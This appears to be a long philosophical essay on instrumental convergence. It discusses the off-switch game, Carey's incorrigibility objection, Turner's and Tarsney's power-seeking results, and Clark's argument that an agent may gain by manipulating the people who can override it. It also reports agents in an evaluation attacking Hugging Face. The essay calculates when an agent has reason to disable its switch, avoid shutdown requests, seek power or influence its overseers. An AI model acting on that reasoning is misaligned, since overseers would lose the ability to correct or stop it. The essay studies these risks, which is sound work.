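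One worry is that designers often can't state precisely what they value, so they reward something only roughly the same. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. In a real but less serious case, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head.

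A goal that works well in training may also work badly elsewhere. One agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as it could and then deforested new environments. Such faults can be hard to find, since a system that aimed to disempower people would have an instrumental reason not to tell them.

Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misalignment. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough to be dangerous. In catastrophic underweighting, a system assigns far too little disvalue to disempowering humans. In rapid swamping, a system values some goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humans.

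A coffee robot might disempower humanity because it gives the harm too little weight, or because doing so would produce enough coffee to outweigh the harm. Suppose disempowering humanity should count 1,000,000 against any plan. A robot that counted it as only 0.005 would seize control even if that added just 0.01 to the value of one cup. A robot that counted it correctly would still seize control if that would produce 200 million more cups, each worth 1. The second robot respects the bound, because its reason to take control weighs no more than the extra coffee. A later section considers ends for which such totals have no limit.

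Thorstad doubts that training will cause errors this large. He thinks early examples of bad goals depend on simple systems whose designers had to write the goal down, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality and what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies and refused to give people tumours. He also expects faulty generalisation to become rarer as systems train in a wider range of environments.

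GPT-4o's answers show that it can recognise the competing reasons, but not how much weight it would give them when acting. A person can know that robbery is wrong and still rob a bank. More capable language models have since harmed others while pursuing means to their ends, which supports Goal Pursuit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had set up an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But these agents were not trying to disempower humanity, so the stronger claim still needs the argument Thorstad asks for.

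### An agent that drops its end

Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's present goals. The usual example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he now wants never to kill anyone and knows that after taking the pill he probably would. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a general version of the argument, in which an agent wholly devoted to maximising a utility function (a scoring of possible outcomes) will never choose an action that it can predict would change that function.

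Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject this. They argue that when an agent abandons its goal, it isn't failing to take a required means to any goal it has. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality, so it gives no grounds for criticizing an agent that chooses the wrong ends or, they think, one that drops an end.

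An example in the discussion of Southan's LessWrong post, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, concerns Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a friend's offer of cake on Tuesday. A critic argued that she fails to achieve her goal once if she drops it and never if she keeps it. Southan replied that she doesn't fail in either case, because if she drops the goal, eating cake is no longer her goal on Tuesday.

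Another critic adapted a case from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. According to the critic, she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue at that moment and is rejecting a necessary means. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that means-rationality permits people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic replied that people are means-irrational because they reject the necessary means, not because they fail to achieve the goal.

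They disagree about which ends to count. Suppose a blue wall is worth 10 to Marian on the first day, and pressing the button raises the chance of a blue wall from 0 to 0.9. Her reason to press the button weighs 9 if we count the end she has when she decides, and nothing if we count the ends she will have the next day. An instrumental reason for a present choice seems to come from present ends, so the critic is right that her reason weighs 9.

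Southan accepts more of this than the paper's title suggests. He said in the discussion that keeping a goal normally makes it more likely to be achieved, and so is usually instrumentally rational, but he claims that abandoning the goal isn't irrational. Some philosophers would agree because they think rationality requires only that people either take the means to an end or give up the end, and Marian gives up the end. But if her ends on the first day determine what she should do, and nothing else counts against pressing the button, it's hard to see what would justify ignoring a reason of 9.

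Other critics thought that the argument applied only to very short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent cares only about how many paperclips its next action will make. Two actions would each make ten, but one would also change the agent's goal to making cakes. The agent has no reason to avoid that action. An agent that cared about its lifetime total would avoid it, because it would make no more paperclips after the change. Southan answered that short-sightedness was irrelevant, since he was making a claim about what rationality requires, not a prediction.

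Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that instrumental rationality would bias even agents whose desires were chosen at random towards preserving those desires. Southan could accept this bias, because a bias isn't a requirement. He also found it plausible that AI systems will keep their goals for other reasons, such as developers building them to care about their goals as people do. But such an explanation wouldn't apply to every possible superintelligence, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to.

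The timing objection concerns keeping one's goals, but the same reasoning may lead to implausible conclusions about shutdown and death. If an agent can't fail at a goal it no longer has, then a robot that lets someone switch it off doesn't fail to fetch the coffee, assuming that it has no goals once it is off. By the same reasoning, a novelist whose only aim was to finish her book could drink poison without any failure of means-rationality. Yet drinking the poison seems clearly to go against her aim. To avoid this result, Southan and colleagues would have to explain why giving up a goal differs from dying before achieving it.

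### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a robot a different kind of goal. The robot wants whatever its human wants, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. In their game, the robot has a plan and can carry it out at once without consulting the human, tell the human about it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. Any outcome that leaves the robot off is worth 0.

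Suppose the plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. The human knows which it is, but the robot doesn't.

| Robot's choice | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is better than acting by 4, because the human prevents a loss of 10 that has a 0.4 chance of occurring. So the robot has an instrumental reason of weight 4 to leave its off switch working. This reason also stays within the bound, since waiting gains at most the 10 that the human saves by stopping a bad plan.

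This robot's only end is what the human wants, and it can learn about that from the human's decision. Unlike the coffee robot that values obedience, it doesn't need a second end to outweigh the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, a robot with this end never does better by disabling the switch, and does strictly better by waiting for the human's decision if the plan could be either good or bad. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average.

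The human's choice has to depend on whether the plan is good. If the human flipped a coin, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act. A switch that might go off at random is a hazard like lightning, and the robot has good reason to protect itself from it.

### When the robot stops waiting

The robot in the example was quite unsure of its plan. If it were 99 per cent sure that the plan was good, acting would be worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so the advantage of waiting would fall from 4 to 0.1. If it were certain, waiting would have no advantage, and any chance that the human would wrongly stop it would make acting better.

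Human error also matters when the robot is uncertain. Let p be the chance that the plan is good, and suppose the human makes the wrong choice with chance e, whichever kind of plan it is. As long as p is at least a half:

value of waiting − value of acting = 10 × (1 − p − e)

The robot should therefore wait only if the human's chance of being wrong is lower than the chance that the plan is bad. With the original chances, the human can err up to 40 per cent of the time, but this falls to 1 per cent when the robot is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

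They also analyse a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the value of its plan follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the reason to wait is:

σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × chance of a correction

Sensitivity is how much more likely the human becomes, on average, to allow a plan when its value rises slightly. A correction is a human choice that overrules the robot's best guess. The formula's first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and its second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the formula's assumptions as typically unrealistic and extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

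Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Such a robot would rarely disable its switch, but it would also be bad at judging which plans to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about its plan only from the human. Suppose the human errs 5 per cent of the time, so that waiting is worth 5.5. If the robot could instead disable its switch and run a test that showed for certain whether the plan was good, it would act only on good plans, which is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information could have a reason to disable the switch before consulting them.

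### Carey's objection

These failures all occur when the robot reasons correctly about the human. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens when the robot's description of human values contains a mistake. The off-switch game is based on CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a general approach in which a robot learns what a human wants while trying to provide it.

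In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. But in 10 per cent of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, even if the instruction persuades it that one value is more likely than the other.

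The error and the bad outcome occur together 5 per cent of the time and contribute −2.5 to the expected value. Even if the robot does the best thing in every other case, the total is −1.05. An off button doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey it.

Carey thinks this defeats the purpose of an off switch, which is to work when other safeguards have failed. Milli and colleagues had earlier proved that a robot's departures from human instructions benefit the human on average if the robot's beliefs about human values are correct. The theorem doesn't cover Carey's faulty robot, whose beliefs are wrong. Robots of this kind may ignore a shutdown command when the human is likely to be choosing badly, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this is a benefit or a flaw. Carey argues that designers will have to use approximations and can't expect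 to account for every way they might be wrong.

*Human Control* (2023) later made the conditions for obedience more explicit. They include that the robot knows the human's preferences from what it has observed, that it controls its own shutdown, and that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. The paper also warns that such agents can often fail to follow shutdown instructions safely.

Carey's alternative is to hard-code obedience, so that the robot shuts down when told to, whatever it believes. The human can then tell the robot to take the safe action and, if it takes the risky one, tell it to shut down. This is worth 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, so 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can.

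Carey tries two ways of removing this incentive. One is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then even a robot without the fault shuts down and does nothing useful. The other is to make shutdown exactly as attractive to the robot as carrying on. This works if the robot loses something by avoiding the button. But if it gains even slightly, for example by using the button's parts for something else, the faulty robot avoids the button and the human loses 50.

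The coffee robot that values obedience has similar problems. If obeying a request to switch off is worth 5 and fetching the coffee is worth only 1, the robot would do better to provoke a request than to fetch the coffee. If disobeying subtracts 5 instead, the robot has no reason to provoke requests, but it could avoid the penalty and keep its 0.95 chance of fetching the coffee by making sure it never hears one. So a designer who wants the robot to remain able to hear requests has to give it a reason for that too.

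## Money and open options: one means to many ends

The coffee robot had a single task, so its reason to stay on could never weigh more than the coffee. Money, health and spare time serve many ends at once, so a reason to get them can outweigh any one of those ends. Suppose Priya wants to learn Portuguese, mend her roof and visit her sister, and each is worth 10 to her. A bonus at work would raise her chance of achieving each by 0.5. Each end adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to her reason to earn the bonus, for a total of 15. That is more than mending the roof is worth, so someone who knew only about the roof might think she cared more about money than about what it was for. But it is less than 30, the value of the three ends together.

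The contributions add up only if the bonus helps with all three ends. If she can spend it on just one and must decide now, its weight falls to 5. It weighs more if she can wait to see which ends remain possible. Suppose the bonus would fully pay for any one of the three, she can afford none of them without it, and each has an independent 0.5 chance of falling through because the course is full, the roofer is busy or her sister is away. The chance that at least one remains possible is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, so the bonus weighs 8.75. Keeping her options open increases the bonus's weight, but if she can buy only one thing, it can't weigh more than 10, the value of the best thing it could buy.

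Money can weigh more than the sum of the separate ends it serves. Either glove alone might be worth 1 to Priya and the pair 10, so money that buys both weighs 10, although the gloves valued separately add up to 2. Money can also prevent harm. If Priya might fall ill, and going untreated would be worth −50, her savings could weigh more than her three original ends combined.

In these cases and in general, the weight of a means is at most the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, as the agent values them. Expected values are averages, so having the means can't be worth more than the best outcome, and lacking it can't be worth less than the worst. Priya's gap is 30 with her three original ends and 80 once the possible illness is included.

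### Shuffling the goals

Priya's ends are known, but the claim of instrumental convergence is about agents whose ends are unknown, so its defenders ask how many possible goals a means would serve. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) answers this for a simple kind of world with a finite number of states, where the agent's actions in each state lead to other states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. At each step the agent collects the number for its current state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards further in the future. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest discounted total.

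In their main example, the agent has three options. It can shut down, which is a single state it can never leave. It can enter a room on the left with two states, one where it can remain and one it must leave at once. Or it can enter a room on the right, where it can remain in either of two states. Neither room has a way out.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best total the agent could collect from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. They leave out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the rest so that it doesn't grow without limit when γ is close to 1:

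power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total from that state − reward in that state)

If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Each of the two states in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. The state on the left where the agent can remain has a power of about 0.61 if γ is 0.5.

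This ranking depends on the range of goals. If the range contains only the goal of being shut down, shutdown has the most power. To avoid choosing a range, Turner and colleagues take any goal and shuffle which state gets which reward. Whenever a shuffled goal favours going left, swapping the rewards of the matching states turns it into one that favours going right. So the shuffled goals that favour the left never outnumber those that favour the right. Those that favour the right can outnumber those that favour the left, because the right has an option with no match on the left.

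The proof requires one part of the world to contain a relabelled copy of another, which is true of few real environments. A looser condition is enough if the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, because then only the places where it can settle matter. Shutdown is one such place, so if the agent could settle in several others by staying on, most shuffled goals favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, a dead player stays on the final screen forever, while a living one can reach thousands of repeating patterns. Avoiding immediate death is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

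Suppose an agent could end up in shutdown or in any of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them and another state gets it in the other 18, so the agent must stay on to get the highest reward in 75 per cent of the assignments.

### How many goals, and how strongly

Counting the goals that favour each option doesn't measure how strongly they favour it. We can calculate both in a toy model. An agent that stays on can choose its favourite of n outcomes, while shutting down leads to one other outcome. Under each goal, every outcome has an independent random value, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so a share n/(n+1) of goals favours staying on.

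For any one goal, the weight of staying on is the value of its favourite open outcome minus the value of shutdown. The highest of n random numbers averages n/(n+1), and shutdown averages 1/2, so the average weight is:

n/(n+1) − 1/2

With three open outcomes this is 0.25. However many outcomes are open, it never reaches 1/2.

Staying on may also cost the agent something it cares about for its own sake. It might have to lie to the people who want to switch it off, for example. If the cost is c and the favourite open outcome is worth m, staying on wins only when shutdown is worth less than m − c. Averaging the chance of this over every possible m gives the share of goals that still favour staying on:

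n/(n+1) − c + c^(n+1)/(n+1)

| Outcomes open | Share favouring staying on | Average weight | Share if staying on costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 28% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.40 | 65% |
| 99 | 99% | 0.49 | 74% |
| As n grows without limit | tends to 100% | tends to 0.50 | tends to 75% |

As the number of options grows without limit, the share approaches 1 − c, so a moderate cost still deters some agents no matter how many options they would have by staying on. At a cost of 1 the share is zero for any n, because the best and worst possible outcomes differ by 1 and no means can be worth more than that difference.

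How many goals favour a means is therefore separate from how strongly they favour it. Dividing every value in the model by 1,000 still leaves 75 per cent of goals in favour of staying on when three outcomes are open, but it cuts the average weight to 0.00025. An agent that gave honesty a weight of only 0.001 would then never lie to stay on. An agent with nothing else at stake, like the robot that cared only about coffee, would still resist being switched off.

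An action that leads to more power can still be the worse choice for most goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is the best one for two-thirds of goals, because for most goals the state with more power is a detour. Power is an average over goals, so a state can have more of it by being much better for a minority of them.

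### Tarsney's decision trees

Turner's theorem covers only goals that add up rewards step by step, but someone who wants to win an election may care only about the result. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, allows for such goals by using decision trees. A tree has points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and final outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each final outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's position is more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

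To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to have a given value, that no pattern of values is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. He then compares four senses in which one position can offer a wider range than another.

| What the more powerful position offers | How an agent with unknown goals chooses |
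|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More likely than not to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely to choose it as not |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | More likely than not to choose it |

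Survival fits the first row. A dead agent can do nothing, so it has only a single lottery. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival keeps that option and adds others. The toy model can include this by letting the agent stay on now and still switch off later without penalty. With three other outcomes open, 75 per cent of goals gain from staying on and the other 25 per cent lose nothing, so the average weight rises from 0.25 to 0.30. Free information also fits the first row, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

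Money comes closest to the second row, because it can make almost any plan more likely to succeed. Tarsney admits that this is a considerable idealisation, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

He also discusses the risks an agent would run for power. Suppose it can accept a modest position worth 0.7, or gamble on a powerful one worth 0.9 and get an outcome worth 0 if the gamble fails. The gamble is better as long as the chance of failure is below about 22 per cent. If the modest position is worth 0.89, the agent will accept a chance of failure of only about 1 per cent. The powerful position is better in both cases, but the risk the agent will accept depends on how much better it is than the modest one.

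We can't rank many positions without knowing more about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can give one outcome of its choice a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first position, because ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected value of 1, compared with 5/6 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second position, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose.

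The gap in the ranking matters less when absolute power is within reach. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, so its position would be worth as much to it as its favourite outcome, and no position could be better for any goal. Tarsney thinks absolute power is probably impossible, but near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals, and where seeking power is risky and usually means giving up things like a quiet private life.

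The general limit still applies to absolute power. If an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and it already expects 0.95, its reason to seek absolute power has a weight of 0.05, so it won't accept much risk to get it. If it expects only 0.1, the weight is 0.9. Tarsney says, without the numbers, that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

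### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but he finds much less convergence. His agent, Sia, has a random desire for each complete way the world might go, including what she does along the way. He assumes that these desires are independent, that they all have the same average strength, and that each is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount.

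If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them would keep her alive or make her rich. This doesn't contradict Turner or the toy model, because Sia has no later decisions to make. Her act fixes the probabilities of the outcomes, so she can't stay on first and then pick her favourite.

With three or more acts, a bias appears towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act is certain to lead to a particular world, and two others are each equally likely to lead to any of four worlds, with no world in common. A random desire for a single world varies more than an average of four such desires, so the certain act is more likely than either of the others to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If the desires follow a bell curve, Sia has about a 40 per cent chance of choosing the certain act and about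 30 per cent for each of the others. Gallow proves that with n acts, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

This bias has no obvious connection with survival or wealth. If Sia is a very new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her running may leave more to chance than shutting her down. Enhancing her own intelligence may also leave more to chance, since she can't predict what she will choose afterwards.

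When Sia makes a series of decisions, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that give her more choices later. More plans begin with such an act, so the best plan is more likely to be one of them. In the toy model, each of the three open outcomes has an even chance of beating shutdown, but the best of the three beats it 75 per cent of the time. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow pointed out that these plans also tend to be less predictable, so the bias against leaving things to chance works against them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. The two can be compared in a variant of the toy model where values follow a bell curve. If shutdown leads to one certain world and each of the three plans for staying on spreads its chances evenly over four worlds, the share of goals favouring staying on falls from 75 to about 65 per cent.

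Having more choices also differs from having more power in the ordinary sense. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes longer to choose from, and that having more options than other people may cause resentment. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be slower if it stopped to gather resources. As with Thorstad's bank robbery, a useful means may not be worth pursuing. Gallow won't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money.

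His weakest assumption is that desires are independent. An agent that wants one outcome usually wants similar ones too. If the toy model's three open outcomes always had equal value, staying on would have only an even chance of beating shutdown. So the share depends on how many outcomes differ in ways the agent cares about, which we can't know without knowing something about its goals.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

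Thorstad objects that Turner's theorem doesn't support the claim behind fears of catastrophe, that many agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. The theorem shows that many goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown and to be in a good position to achieve them. An agent that wanted to save the whales would want to be in a good position to save them, and that would do humanity no harm. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. Disempowering people might also close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, so keeping options open doesn't clearly require it.

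In the toy model, an agent with 99 open outcomes gains only about 0.0001 on average from having one more. If disempowering people only added to the agent's options, a very small objection would outweigh the gain. The gain from disempowering them could be much larger if they were likely to stop the agent from getting the outcome it picked.

Tarsney partly answers the objection that seeking power needn't harm anyone. He grants that one agent can gain power without another losing it. For example, if friends ordering pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it, so seeking power means disempowering them to some extent. Tarsney acknowledges that the extent is an open question, as do Turner and colleagues.

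Another objection concerns how easy the problem would be to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but can never leave. Each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner's theorem most shuffled goals favour going there. With 97 outcomes inside Dreamland and 3 outside, only 3 per cent of random goals would favour staying out.

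A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. Thorstad sympathises with that answer but thinks a defender who gives it must give up counting states, which was also the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

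The best reply is to count only differences that the agent cares about. An agent with work to do in the world would care about many differences outside Dreamland and hardly any inside it, so Dreamland would count as roughly one outcome, just as shutdown does. The conclusion then holds for that agent, but only given an assumption about its goals. Tarsney's first kind of power avoids the difficulty without this assumption, because it involves no relabeling. If an agent can stay out of Dreamland for now and enter later without losing anything, then waiting is at least as good for every goal, however many states Dreamland has. In Thorstad's example the agent can't wait, because it must choose at the fork.

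Thorstad's most serious objection is that shuffled goals are a poor guide to how an actual agent will behave. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, whatever it would have done with its values rearranged. The shuffled goals matter only if it could easily have had one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffled goals that favour crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to commit one. He expects a superintelligent agent, even with imperfect training, to learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

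Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that an agent may be more likely to have some of the shuffled goals than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may be hard to find a version of a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

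Later theorems rely less on these idealisations, and *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes two. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result from optimal agents to a wide range of decision rules that can be pointed at different goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) replaced the shuffled goals with goals that fit an agent's training, and argued that an agent that learns one of these is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is the best answer to Thorstad, because the agent could easily have had any of the goals that fit its training. But it assumes that training leaves the agent with such a goal, and Clark stresses that it is a mathematical argument, not an experiment.

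The main disagreement is therefore about how far training narrows the range of goals. Suppose that 99 out of 100 systems learned to assign a penalty of at least 1 to resisting shutdown in the toy model, while the last had random values and no such penalty. With three open outcomes, fewer than 1 in 100 systems would resist. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. But he thinks that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so a critic has to show that the chance is small. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is low and it would lose a lot by failing.

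### A reason to escape human override

Clark tries to avoid the dispute about random goals by making no assumption about which goals are common. Suppose an agent treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect human intervention to correct any of its mistakes. If people might override the agent, and an override would set back its goal, then the agent can serve that goal by making an override less likely.

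An agent that aims at human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may have a reason to win over or manipulate the few people who can override it, so that they keep their authority but never use it. Suppose total human welfare is worth 100, shared equally among 8 billion people, and 800 of them hold the override. Even if manipulating those 800 destroyed all of their welfare, the loss would be only 0.00001. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they will intervene and reduce total welfare by 50, the reason to remove that chance has a weight of 0.5. The reason to manipulate them is therefore well within the bound, but still 50,000 times as strong as the reason against.

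These figures assume that the agent adds up welfare person by person, that only the overseers suffer, and that it sees no benefit in being overseen. Clark considers the last assumption the most important. If the agent thought there was also a 1 per cent chance that the overseers would prevent a mistake that would mean a loss of 60, oversight would be worth 0.6 to it and it would have reason to leave them alone. The robot in the off-switch game had the same kind of reason to wait for its human. Clark acknowledges disagreement about how common agents with settled goals are.

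He also concedes Gallow's point about strength. Knowing that a goal favours escaping override, but not how strongly, "yields an incentive, not a prediction". An agent might try to remove its overseers, influence them, make itself indispensable to them or simply comply, depending on the drawbacks of each. If the chance of an override were one in a billion, the reason to remove that chance would have a weight of only 0.00000005, and the welfare of the 800 overseers would be reason enough not to try.

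## A wine that improves every year: ends with no upper limit

Most of the ends considered so far, such as a cup of coffee, have a fixed value, but some ends can always go better. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary wine eventually goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. Pollock asks when we should drink it. Suppose its owner, Nadia, will also live forever. Every year, she could get a better drink by waiting another year. But if she always waits, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than opening it on the day she bought it.

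Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, credit Landesman (1995) with a realistic variant about a charitable trust. Suppose the trustees could save 100 lives by spending everything today. Their fund grows by 5 per cent a year and the price of saving a life rises by 2 per cent, so by waiting a century they could save about 1,800. Waiting for a larger gain is often sensible, as it was for the hospital that closed its theatre to install a steriliser. But trustees who repeat this reasoning every year never save anyone. Unlike the owner of a single bottle, they could spend a little each year, but the argument for waiting applies to each pound separately.

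### A capped wine with no best year

The puzzle doesn't require the wine's value to grow without limit. Suppose that its quality in year n is n/(n+1), so it is 0.5 in year 1, 0.9 in year 9 and 0.99 in year 99. The quality never reaches 1, but each further year still adds something:

gain from waiting one more year = 1 / ((n+1)(n+2))

This is always above zero, so no year is the best year to drink the wine. The longer Nadia plans to wait before drinking, the closer she gets to 1, but if she waits forever she gets nothing. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes cases like this as a discontinuity at infinity. Plausible principles seem to approve every choice in an infinite sequence, but making all of them leads to a result far worse than the value the sequence was approaching.

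### The self who will stop

In year 9, Nadia can have a drink worth 0.9. If she will wait and drink in year 10, she will get about 0.909, so her reason to wait weighs about 0.009. If she will never drink, waiting gets her nothing, and her reason to wait weighs −0.9. If waiting means that she will drink either next year or never, she should wait only if she is more than 99 per cent sure that she will drink. By year 99 she would have to be more than 99.99 per cent sure, because waiting another year would add so little.

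Each reason to wait therefore depends on the person eventually drinking the wine. The weight of Professor Procrastinate's reason to accept the review likewise depended on whether he would write it.

Arntzenius and colleagues find a similar mistake in a puzzle they call Trumped. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, and the man accepts because Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. As the man leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. He accepts this offer and every later one, so he spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Arntzenius and colleagues add that we can't say which offers he should take without knowing more, such as whether God would return after a refusal.

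Nadia can see the mistake and still not know when to drink the wine. Suppose she can predict her own choices correctly. If she would drink the wine in some later year, she has reason to wait for that year. So she has reason to drink now only if she would never drink it later. But if she would never drink it later, next year she would be in the same position and would have reason to drink it at once. There is no policy that she could both foresee and have reason to follow every year.

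### When the bottle can spoil

Real bottles can spoil. Suppose the wine is worth 1 today and its quality grows by 10 per cent a year, but each year it has a 5 per cent chance of spoiling and becoming worthless. Waiting a year then multiplies its expected value by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045. The last column of the table shows what happens if the wine's value is capped at ten times its value today.

| Planned year | Quality if unspoiled | Chance it survives | Expected value | Expected value with the cap |
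|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 60% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 29% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 0.6% | 82 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 190 million | 0.0035% | 6,700 | 0.0004 |

Without the cap, a plan to drink in year 100 is worth about 82 times as much as drinking now, even though Nadia has a more than 99% chance of ending up with nothing. A plan to drink in year 200 is better still. If she keeps postponing, the bottle will certainly spoil eventually.

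A slightly higher risk reverses the advice. If the yearly chance of spoiling is 10 per cent, waiting a year multiplies the expected value by 0.99, so Nadia should drink the wine today. Waiting increases the expected value only if the yearly risk is below 1 in 11.

With the cap, the best year is 24. After that, the wine's quality can barely improve, but the risk of spoiling continues. Adding a risk of spoiling also creates a best year for the wine whose quality is n/(n+1). If the risk is 5 per cent each year, the best year is 4, when the expected value is about 0.65.

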